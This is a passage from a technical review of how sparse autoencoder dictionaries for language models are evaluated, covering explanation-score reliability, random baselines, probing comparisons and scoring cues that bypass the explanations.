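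A high score on a random network can be correct. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still does some basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and a dictionary might capture that faithfully. A latent that fires on a single word could have an accurate description in a trained or a random network. Its score would be correct but would not be evidence of anything the model learned.

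Korznikov and colleagues randomise the dictionary instead of the language model, fixing some of the dictionary's weights at or near random values and training the rest. The best of these dictionaries nearly match fully trained ones on standard measures. This method tests whether a score depends on what the autoencoder learned, whereas randomising the language model tests whether it depends on what that model learned. The random directions that Cunningham and colleagues used are an easier baseline to beat because they involve no training. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They say a new design that clearly beat their baselines would provide stronger evidence of genuine learning.

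### Useful work compared with simpler methods

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that dictionaries should be tested on a real task where good results are hard to fake. They chose probing, which trains a small classifier to predict something about the text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use all the activation values, but their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They expected this to help when data are scarce or messy, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should overfit less.

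They assembled 113 datasets and five standard probing methods, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries. To avoid cherry-picking, they tried every available method, kept the one that did best on validation data, and applied it to new test data, as a practitioner would. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

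| Condition | What they changed | Result with SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Nothing | Selected for 14 of 113 datasets; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
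| Altered test text | Translations, changed names and similar, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

A latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because it does not fire on the French phrase at all. Its description could earn a high explanation score on English text and still overstate how general the latent is. A latent can also be useful when its description is wrong. One picked out Italian concepts with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

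Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation in the text rather than its activation on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they used only the last token. After the researchers gave ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly seeing promising results disappear once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

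The usual statistics predicted these results poorly. Dictionaries with a higher L0 made better probes, although Gao and colleagues had found the latents in such dictionaries harder to explain. Newer designs reconstruct activations better, but a comparison of eight designs found only a slight and statistically insignificant improvement in probing.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results on a task closer to safety work, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt.

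An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of about 0.999 even on the new prompts. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction scored 0.001 lower than one on the original activations in training, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered for this task, and explained variance cannot reveal such a loss.

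Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, but they do not consider it useless. By inspecting latents, they had noticed that only the harmless prompts in an early version of their data contained questions. They removed this and other accidental clues before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar flaws in two of their datasets, then found that logistic regression could also expose them.

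Sam Marks, who also co-wrote SAEBench, objects that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well a dictionary decomposes activations. That hypothesis may be false for any method, so even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this on three tasks, where they had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On two of the tasks, dropping the less relevant latents raised AUC on altered text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the alteration had lowered it.

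Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against sparse autoencoders if linear probes work on that task and SAE probes do not. Nanda would have accepted a slightly worse result, but thought the size of the gap implied that the dictionary had missed the right concept. Either harmful intent is not a real concept for the model, or the dictionary is poor. Probing alone cannot show which is true, so these results are stronger evidence about the usefulness of SAEs than about the quality of the decomposition.

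More recent work suggests that the choice of tasks also matters. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new autoencoder design beat existing ones on SAEBench's probing tasks but did only marginally better than them on the 113 datasets. Task results also need null baselines, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries did nearly as well as trained ones on SAEBench's probing tasks.

### Where the views agree and where they part

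These views are largely compatible because they concern different claims. Korznikov and colleagues measured an average explanation score of 0.90 for a BatchTopK dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. This score can be an accurate measure of how often the scorer classified test passages correctly using the descriptions, and it can help someone choose between this dictionary and another that went through the same test. But it is weak evidence that training found meaningful features, because a partly random dictionary scored 0.88. It also doesn't show whether the dictionary would outperform a linear probe on any task.

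The views part, or depend on unsettled facts, on seven points:

1. Whether a score stays the same when someone repeats the test. Anyone who treats scores as measures has to assume that it roughly does, and van der Ben and colleagues found that it often does not.
2. Whether a description can score well for reasons unrelated to its content. If a scorer can guess correctly from the passages alone, the score is not evidence about the description.
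3. Whether random networks and random dictionaries score as well as trained ones. Heap and colleagues often found little difference between random and trained networks, but Karvonen and colleagues found that trained models generally did significantly better on SAEBench.
4. Whether dead and dense latents are defects. Gao and colleagues changed their training method to prevent dead latents, whereas Smith and colleagues are unsure whether developers should try to remove dense ones.
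5. Whether splitting and absorption rates describe the dictionary as a whole or mainly the concepts that researchers chose to test. SAEBench measures absorption on a single task, identifying the first letter of a word.
6. Whether a sample of latents can represent the rest. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents per dictionary and Heap and colleagues scored 100, while Smith and colleagues argue that an average should give more weight to latents that fire often.
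7. How much an outsider can check when the developer controls the model, the evaluation text and the scoring procedure.

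## Does a score stay the same when the test is repeated?

In a 2026 audit, Chanin ran SAEBench five times on the same dictionary, and the average explanation score hardly changed. In another audit that year, Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly while changing parts of the procedure, and the highest-scoring latents often differed from one test to the next. These results are compatible because the average over many latents can stay the same while individual scores change.

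### Five runs of the same benchmark

Chanin repeated the test on a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using a new random seed and a new random sample of 1,000 latents for each run. The average explanation score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs, or 0.5% of the average. For three other dictionaries, one each for Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the variation was 0.4%. The language models that wrote and tested the descriptions cost about $30 for the whole exercise.

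Chanin then worked out how far apart the scores of two dictionaries must be before a single run of each can show a real difference. The difference between two scores varies more than either score alone, by a factor of √2. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation $s$, so Chanin multiplies it by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 for 95% confidence:

$$\text{minimum reliable difference} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

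With $s$ = 0.004, this comes to 0.016. A dictionary that scores 0.85 in one run is therefore too close to 0.839 to tell whether the two differ, but one that scores 0.86 probably does differ.

Some of the variation comes from the choice of latents. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002. Scores also vary more when fewer latents are sampled. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* averages each dictionary's score over a random 100 of the 1,000 latents, which should roughly triple the standard deviation and raise the minimum reliable difference to about 0.05.

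The threshold holds only if the rest of the procedure stays the same. For a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 latents, Chanin's average of 0.820 was close to the 0.828 that Karvonen and colleagues published. But in a separate experiment that scored 200 latents per run, the same dictionary averaged 0.790. A smaller sample makes an average noisier but shouldn't lower it, so something else in the set-up may have changed.

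A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some other SAEBench measures against artificial data with known features, but could not check explanation scores this way because they need real text.

### Changing one part of the test at a time

Van der Ben and colleagues studied one dictionary of 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and one of 65,536 latents for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They scored each latent by simulation, detection, fuzzing and a version of purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage shows the described concept. The score is high if the latent is most active on the passages with high ratings.

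Normally the explainer saw the ten 32-token passages on which the latent was most active. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- **Text:** the Pile (the collection on which both dictionaries were trained), C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia or code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random sets of ten passages, each taken from the latent's 100 most activating passages in the Pile.
- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
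- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.
- **Dictionary design:** BatchTopK, Matryoshka or the original ReLU design.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout, so the results do not measure how changing the scorer affects the scores. They also cover only one layer of each model and between 100 and 267 latents per condition.

### Measuring agreement between runs

Suppose someone runs the SAEBench test twice on five latents and counts the correct answers out of 14:

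| Latent | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 12 |
| B | 13 | 11 |
| C | 12 | 14 |
| D | 11 | 13 |
| E | 10 | 10 |

The average score was 12 out of 14, or 0.857, in both runs. But the two highest-scoring latents were A and B in the first run and C and D in the second.

The *intraclass correlation* measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between latents:

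$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

In the example, four latents' scores change by two answers between the two runs, so each has a variance of 2. The fifth doesn't change, so the average variance within a latent is 1.6. The latents' average scores (13, 12, 13, 12 and 10) have a variance of 1.5. Because each is an average of two runs, noise alone would produce a variance of 1.6/2 = 0.8, which leaves 0.7 for real differences between latents. The intraclass correlation is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.6), or 0.30.

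Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation* that below 0.5, the unwanted variation is larger than the variation of interest. An estimate can fall slightly below zero if repeated scores of one latent differ more than expected by chance, given the differences between latents.

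Researchers who pick out the most interpretable latents for further study care mainly about the top of the ranking. To measure how well the top of the ranking repeats, van der Ben and colleagues take the top $k$ latents from each of two tests and divide the number in both lists by the number in at least one. They then divide this fraction by its value for random lists, $k/(2N-k)$ for $N$ latents, and call the result *lift*. With 250 latents, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 latents on average and have a lift of about 1, while identical lists have a lift of 49. In the toy example, the top-two lists share no latents, so the lift is zero.

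### Agreement for each scoring method

The table gives the intraclass correlation for Pythia-160M, followed by Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
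| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation scores barely depend on the wording of a description, but their reliability is close to zero when new passages are drawn. For one Pythia latent, the explainer wrote almost the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the description hardly changed, the spread must come mainly from the passages used in the test. Van der Ben and colleagues found that descriptions stayed very similar between draws even though scores did not, so comparing descriptions can't replace repeating the test.

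They may have made simulation look less reliable than it usually is. They describe their simulation score as a correlation over tokens, but their published prompt asks the scorer for one number per passage. If they correlated only about 20 numbers, a useless description's score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Bills and colleagues' original version uses hundreds of tokens.

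Detection was the steadiest method overall. With a paraphrased description, about nine of the ten best latents stayed in the top ten in both models. With a new draw, two top-ten lists shared fewer than one latent on average, as they did for simulation. Individual detection scores did not change much, though. The test used 20 passages, so one changed answer moves a score by 0.05. Judging from the published spreads, a typical Pythia latent's score moved by about that much between draws. The lasting differences between latents were only about half as large. If most latents score about the same, a detection score can be quite steady but nearly useless for ranking them.

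Fuzzing was the weakest method because its scores changed even when only the wording did. Its reliability across draws was the highest of the four methods but still poor, at 0.35 and 0.16. In most conditions its average score was between 0.51 and 0.57, too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing to separate good descriptions from bad ones. The version that Paulo and colleagues used scored well above guessing and may be more reliable, but they did not test it this way.

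### How errors cancel in an average

A latent's score in one run consists of its long-run score, an error specific to that latent, and any shift that affects all latents in the run. If the errors are independent and each run scores the same $n$ latents, the variance of the dictionary average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2_{\text{shift}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{n}$$

Averaging shrinks the individual errors but not the shared shift. With 1,000 latents, individual errors become about 32 times smaller.

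Averaging over many latents cancels much of the noise in their individual scores, which can explain why Chanin found such stable averages. When Chanin rescored the same 1,000 latents, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002. If the scores did not shift together between runs, a single latent's score had a standard deviation of about 0.002 × √1,000, or 0.06, slightly less than the value of one answer out of 14. A typical latent could therefore gain or lose almost one correct answer from run to run while the average barely changed. Chanin reported only averages, so it is unclear how much the ranking of latents changed.

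The detection results of van der Ben and colleagues show both effects. Across the five draws, the average score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 for Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 for Apertus, but the top-ten lists had almost nothing in common. The averages alone would not reveal that the rankings had changed.

Simulation is different, because the averages changed too:

| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
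|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

If the errors in the scores of more than 200 Pythia latents were independent, the average should move by only about 0.02. The actual changes are far larger and almost identical for the two models, so each draw must have raised or lowered most latents' scores together. A larger sample of latents would not have removed this shift. Perhaps the same random seed picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100 passages, and some sets of positions contained a wider range of activations than others. Van der Ben and colleagues do not discuss this pattern.

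The shift also affects their measure of reliability. For draws, they used a form of the intraclass correlation that assumes no systematic difference between repeats, so it counts a shift in all the scores as disagreement even if the ranking stays the same. Liljequist and colleagues call this form "invalid and misleading" when such a difference exists. The published averages and spreads allow a rough correction for the shift, which raises the simulation value from −0.02 to about 0.12 for Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 for Apertus. Both are still very poor. The lift, which a shared shift cannot change, was also near chance, at 0.82 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus.

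### Noise or real specialisation

A latent that responds to source code should behave differently on GitHub code and on Wikipedia, so low agreement between texts could reflect real specialisation rather than an unreliable test. Of the 258 Pythia latents that fired on the sample from the Pile, only 190 also fired on the other three texts, so some latents had no score on some texts.

This can happen even when the test is not at fault, as with one Pythia latent. On the Pile, the explainer described it as firing on bacterial species, often in the context of infection, but on GitHub code the description was about computer viruses. Both descriptions scored well in simulation (0.87 and 0.79), so the latent may respond to a broader idea of infection.

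Van der Ben and colleagues answer the objection by comparing the Pile with C4. They report poor agreement between the two, even though both are largely general web text and specialisation should therefore matter little. They cite a top-ten lift of 0.68 for simulation in both models. In their full results, however, 0.68 is the average for Pythia across all pairs of texts, not just the Pile and C4, and the same average for Apertus is 0.97. The Pile also includes scientific papers and code, so the two collections are not similar enough to support the argument.

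Some of their other results are more convincing. They expected average scores to differ most between the least similar texts, but the differences were about the same size for most pairs. Changing the text also often reduced agreement no more than drawing new passages from the same text. For detection on Apertus, the intraclass correlation was 0.41 across four different texts but only 0.07 across draws from the Pile. On Pythia, the values were 0.15 and 0.18. If specialisation caused most of the disagreement, scores should have agreed better within the Pile than across texts, but only fuzzing showed this clearly. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests on different texts used each latent's ten strongest passages while the draws came from its top 100. Still, specialisation probably explains only part of the disagreement.

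A latent's description can also change while its score stays about the same. One Apertus latent scored between 0.68 and 0.82 in simulation on all four texts, but the explainer described it as firing on headings and titles in the Pile, physical properties in C4, statements attributed to someone in Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub. Anyone who saw only one of these descriptions and its score would probably think the latent was narrower than it is.

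### Comparing dictionaries

Researchers often use explanation scores to claim that one dictionary design is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated the variance due to each of the five things they changed, as a share of the total for all five. For simulation, the draw of passages accounted for 50% on Pythia and 47% on Apertus, and for purity, 63% and 62%. Text was the largest source for detection, at 60% and 46%. The design of the dictionary accounted for at most 3% in every case except detection on Apertus, where it was 15%.

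These shares probably understate the effect of design on averages. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three designs and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four texts. These ranges are similar, yet design accounts for 2% of the variance and text for 38%. The likely reason is that researchers can score the same latent on each text, so all the changes in its score count towards the share for text. A latent in one dictionary has no exact counterpart in another, so only differences between averages count towards the share for design. The small shares are therefore good evidence that individual latents' scores depend heavily on the procedure, but weaker evidence that designs have similar averages.

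However, the averages do not give a consistent ranking of designs. On Pythia, the ReLU dictionary beat the Matryoshka dictionary by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation, but the difference was only 0.10 in purity and 0.01 in fuzzing. On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 in detection, while the other two designs averaged 0.62. But the same BatchTopK dictionary averaged about 0.60 when the researchers varied the draw and 0.62 when they varied the explainer, so the design's apparent advantage is no larger than the difference between experiments.

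Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws before drawing conclusions from a difference. They treat an intraclass correlation below 0.5 or a lift below 2 as a warning.

Chanin approached the same problem by training four new dictionaries, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scoring them at 27 points during training. Explanation scores rose as training progressed, as a measure of quality should. But the differences between the four dictionaries were only 1.8 times as large as the typical jitter from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 14.2 times for explained variance. Chanin considers picking the best dictionary from a single checkpoint "roughly a coin flip" when this ratio is below 2.

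Chanin also trained four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed in only one setting, using three random seeds for each. The setting accounted for 16% of the variance in explanation scores, the training seed for 11% and differences between checkpoints for 72%. In simulations of pure noise, the setting's share exceeded 10% about one time in fifty, so 16% is only weak evidence of a real effect. The highest-scoring dictionary was not the same for all three seeds, but the rankings agreed fairly well (average rank correlation 0.67). Ranking the dictionaries by explained variance instead gave the same order for every seed.

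The experiment used only three seeds and one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and some of the variation between checkpoints may be real improvement during training. It still shows why the minimum reliable difference of 0.016 is not enough to compare training methods. That threshold covers only the noise from repeating the test on two finished dictionaries. If one dictionary beats another by 0.02, it probably does score higher on SAEBench, but retraining both with new seeds could reverse the result.

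## Can a score be earned without reading the explanation?

The software that builds an explanation-scoring test often constructs the activating and non-activating items differently. A scorer could use such a difference to answer correctly whatever the description says. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for these cues in public scoring data and wrote simple rules to exploit them. These *explanation-free* rules use only token positions, marks and the order of passages, and ignore both the description and the text.

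Some of these rules outscored the language models that had read the descriptions, which shows that the cues exist but not that the language models use them. The evidence on whether they do is limited and mixed, and nobody has yet shown that the cues have made published comparisons wrong.

### Counting the marks

Most of Chen's data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries with descriptions and scores for their latents. For one GPT-2 small dictionary, it stores fuzzing results, in which a language model judged whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the description. Chen sampled 500 latents at random, which had 1,001 scoring runs in total, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 activating passages and 5 non-activating ones.

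In each activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In each non-activating passage, it marks as many tokens as are active in the average activating passage, rounded up. That average includes tokens too weakly active to be marked, so the non-activating passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

Suppose five activating passages have 2, 3, 5, 4 and 2 active tokens, and the software marks only those that reach the 30% threshold, which number 1, 2, 2, 4 and 1. The average number of active tokens is 3.2, so the software marks four tokens in every non-activating passage. Answering "no" to passages with exactly four marks and "yes" to all others is then correct for every non-activating passage and four of the five activating ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.9.

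On the stored runs this rule reached 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models. But Chen gave the rule the number of marks on non-activating passages in advance, which the language models did not have. Chen also tried three rules without that number:

| Rule | What it needs to know | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" if the passage has the non-activating number of marks | That number | 0.969 | 0.981 |
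| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run | Marks on all passages in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if its number of marks is not the most common in the run | Marks on all passages in the run | 0.173 | 0.442 |
| "Yes" if its marks form one unbroken span | Marks on that passage | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| Stored language-model scorers | Description and marked text | 0.838 | 0.794 |

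The rule based on the most common number fails because activating passages outnumber the others four to one, so the most common number usually belongs to activating passages, which the rule rejects. The span rule probably works because a latent often fires on a single word or phrase, while the software scatters the wrong marks. Chen thought of these rules after seeing the first results, so the two successful ones needed testing on new latents. On 500 new latents from the same dictionary, they scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

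The Gemma results are inconclusive because they cover only 27 runs on 12 latents. The rule that looks for the most heavily marked passage scored 0.044 higher than the language models, but the 95% interval runs from −0.134 to 0.171. The span rule scored 0.064 lower, with an interval from −0.154 to 0.045. Chen searched 21 other dictionaries and 3,000 more Gemma latents for stored runs and found only one.

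When EleutherAI first described fuzzing in 2024, it set the number of wrong marks to the average number of marked tokens and asked for "more principled ways" to create wrongly marked examples. Matching the average would weaken the cue but not remove it, because the number of marks would still vary among correctly marked passages and stay the same among wrongly marked ones.

### Centred passages

Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and the software crops them around the latent's strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token in 91% of activating passages. The software chooses the wrong marks with a fixed random seed, so they fall on the same positions each time and almost never on the ninth. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the explanation, scored 0.979.

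Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the scoring code. The reconstruction matters most for the centre rule, which would score 0.880 and would not reliably beat the language models if the wrong marks fell at random positions. The reconstruction is probably right. Chen later ran the scoring software that Neuronpedia appears to have used, and it produced the same marks for all 50,699 items. In every run, it also reproduced the stored order of the passages, which depends on the seed.

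Centring also makes it possible to score well in simulation without reading a latent's description. A rule that predicts activity only on the ninth token for every latent has an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. On a subset of about 50 latents, this rule scored 0.72, while Llama 3.1 8B, which read the descriptions, scored 0.39.

Other scoring software has different cues. The Gemma runs use 127-token passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scores only 0.552 on them. The current version of EleutherAI's scoring library does not centre passages by default, but in non-activating passages it always marks the token three quarters of the way through. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. SAEBench centres its passages but shows them without marks, so rules that rely on marks cannot work there.

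### Strongest passages first

OpenAI's public simulation data for GPT-2 XL neurons include both top-activating and random passages, and each neuron's file lists the five top-activating passages first. Without using the explanation, Chen's rule predicts activity on every token of the first five passages and none on the rest. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the neurons' actual activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

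GPT-4 did not see the passages in this order, so it cannot have used this cue. The result shows how well a simulator can score by recognising which passages activate a neuron strongly, even if it cannot identify the words that matter. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0 and 8 in one two-token passage and 0 and 0 in another. A simulator that predicts 1 for both tokens of the first passage and 0 for both tokens of the second has a correlation of 0.58, although it does not distinguish the active token from its neighbour.

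Chen separates the two kinds of success by splitting the simulation score into a within-passage part and a between-passage part:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{(1-v)(1-u)}\;R_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{v\,u}\;R_{\text{between}}$$

Here $v$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $u$ is the same share for the predictions. $R_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each one's passage average. $R_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length.

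In the two-passage example, a third of the variation in real activations lies between passages ($v = 1/3$). A perfect simulator would get 2/3 of its score from the first term and 1/3 from the second. A simulator that gives every token in a passage the same value gets nothing from the first term and at most $\sqrt{v}$, or 0.58, from the second. For OpenAI's 400 neurons, this maximum averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's score of 0.160.

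Splitting the score into between-passage and within-passage parts can change how a comparison looks. Chen also ran the simulation test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. Most of this lead came from judging whole passages, with 0.027 from the between-passage part and only 0.010 from the within-passage part. Jev had no lead in rank correlation.

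Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found a related problem with mixing top-activating and random inputs. They took correct concept labels for neurons in vision and language models, then made each concept too broad by adding the label to random inputs until it was twice as common, which should lower a good score. Correlation over ordinary inputs fell for 99.9% of neurons, but correlation over an even mixture of top-activating and random inputs fell for only 60%, because the mixture contains so few ordinary inputs that it often misses the false labels. Correlation over the mixture was also worse at separating correct from incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function was already known, with an average precision of 0.66, compared with 0.88 over ordinary inputs.

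### Whether scorers use the cues

A *shuffled-explanation control* gives the scorer a description of a different latent. If the scorer relied only on cues outside the description, its score would stay high. When Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer random descriptions, its median score fell from about 0.75 to 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, almost exactly chance.

This control can fail to detect a scorer's use of cues. A scorer might reject every passage when the description is plainly wrong, and use cues only to settle doubtful cases when the description is roughly right. Its score would still fall to chance with a wrong description, even though cues had raised its score with the right one.

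To test for this, Chen kept the text and the description the same and changed only the marks. Each non-activating passage received the marks of an activating passage, so that no rule based on marks alone could be expected to beat 0.5. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 0.861 on the 500 latents with the original marks, and its score changed by −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Llama's score evidently did not depend on the mark cues. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.028 higher without the cues, though its score should have fallen if they had been helping. However, a quarter of Gemma's replies were in a format the software could not read.

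The stored results suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash partly followed the centre cue. It accepted activating passages with an unmarked centre 24 percentage points less often than other activating passages in the same run. For Llama the difference was under 4 points and could easily be chance. Passages with an unmarked centre may be harder for other reasons too. Even where the centre rule gave the wrong answer, Gemini was right 64% of the time. Chen could not repeat the test with changed marks on Gemini because Google had withdrawn the model in June 2026. Neither stored scorer seemed to use the number of marks as the counting rule does.

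Older evidence suggests that scorers miss easy cues. EleutherAI reported in 2024 that its fuzzing scorer "utterly fails" to recognise wrongly marked examples, though counting the marks should have been enough to identify many of them.

Training a scorer on such data is riskier. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens activate a latent, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without descriptions scored 0.438, so most of the performance did not require them. On text without the centring cue, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

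Chen cut 64-token passages from web pages so that the peak activation could fall anywhere in a passage. Each of 49 latents had about five passages cut around an activation and five random ones. Predicting activity at the same position in every passage was now almost useless, scoring 0.015 even with the best position chosen afterwards. Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from the within-passage part, so Jev was mostly identifying the right tokens rather than the right passages. Llama 3.1 8B also did better with real descriptions, scoring 0.194 against 0.019 with shuffled ones. A description's content can therefore earn a score even when position is almost no help.

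### Whether the cues distort comparisons

If a cue raised every latent's score by the same amount, the average would be too high but the ranking would not change. The cue would distort comparisons only if it raised the scores of some latents or dictionaries more than others.

Chen tested whether centring determined how Jev's simulation scores ranked the 49 latents. If it did, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's centred passages should correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the randomly cut passages. Instead, the rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's scores on the randomly cut passages. Under the criteria Chen had fixed in advance, the result was "ranking harm not shown".

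This is weaker than evidence that there is no harm, because nobody knows how large a real distortion would have to be for the test to detect it. Chen tried to check the test's sensitivity by inserting the centre token a second time in each passage to create a stronger artificial cue. This raised Jev's average score by 0.063 but hardly changed the order of the latents, so there was no distortion for the test to detect.

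Jev's average was also higher on the Neuronpedia passages, at 0.478 against 0.331, because of their length rather than their centring. When Chen varied the two separately, 17-token passages scored 0.46 centred and 0.47 uncentred, while 64-token passages scored 0.38 and 0.39. Average scores from tests with different passage lengths are therefore hard to compare, even if nothing reveals the answer.

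Cues vary between dictionaries. Across five dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models, the mark-counting rule scored between 0.925 and 0.969, a wider range than some published differences in fuzzing scores. For example, Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents and 0.73 for one with 16,000. The counting rule scored 0.028 lower on the larger dictionary, so the number of marks cannot explain that dictionary's higher fuzzing score.

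Changing the marks moved the gap between Llama's scores for these two dictionaries by only 0.004. But with the original marks, Llama scored the larger dictionary slightly lower, by an amount that could be chance. Since Llama did not reproduce the published difference, this experiment cannot show whether cues contributed to it.

### Why repeating the test misses a cue

When researchers draw new passages, the software crops and marks them in the same way as before, so any cue that helps a scorer is present in every run. If the cue helps equally on all latents, every average is too high by the same amount and the runs still agree.

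If the cue's effect differs between latents, it can make a test look more reliable. In the earlier example of five latents scored twice, real differences between latents had a variance of 0.7 and noise had a variance of 1.6, which gave an intraclass correlation of 0.30. Suppose a cue also gives each latent a fixed bonus unrelated to how well its description fits, and these bonuses have a variance of 2.4. The intraclass correlation becomes (0.7 + 2.4)/(0.7 + 2.4 + 1.6), or 0.66. By the usual standard, reliability has improved from poor to moderate, although most of the lasting difference between latents now comes from the cue.

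Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether scores repeat, so their results do not rule out such cues. Simulation scores hardly changed when they paraphrased the descriptions, and they take this as confirmation that the scores depend on meaning. That inference needs more support, because a rule that doesn't use the explanation would also give every paraphrase the same score. Their experiment with a different explainer is better evidence. Simulation scores agreed less when another model wrote the descriptions, which would not happen if the scores did not depend on the descriptions.

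## Do random networks and random dictionaries score as well?

A trivial latent, such as one for a single word, can score high even when the scorer relies on the latent's description and not on cues. Such latents can appear even in an untrained network, because the network maps each word to the same vector every time. Null baselines measure how much of a score can come from patterns this simple.

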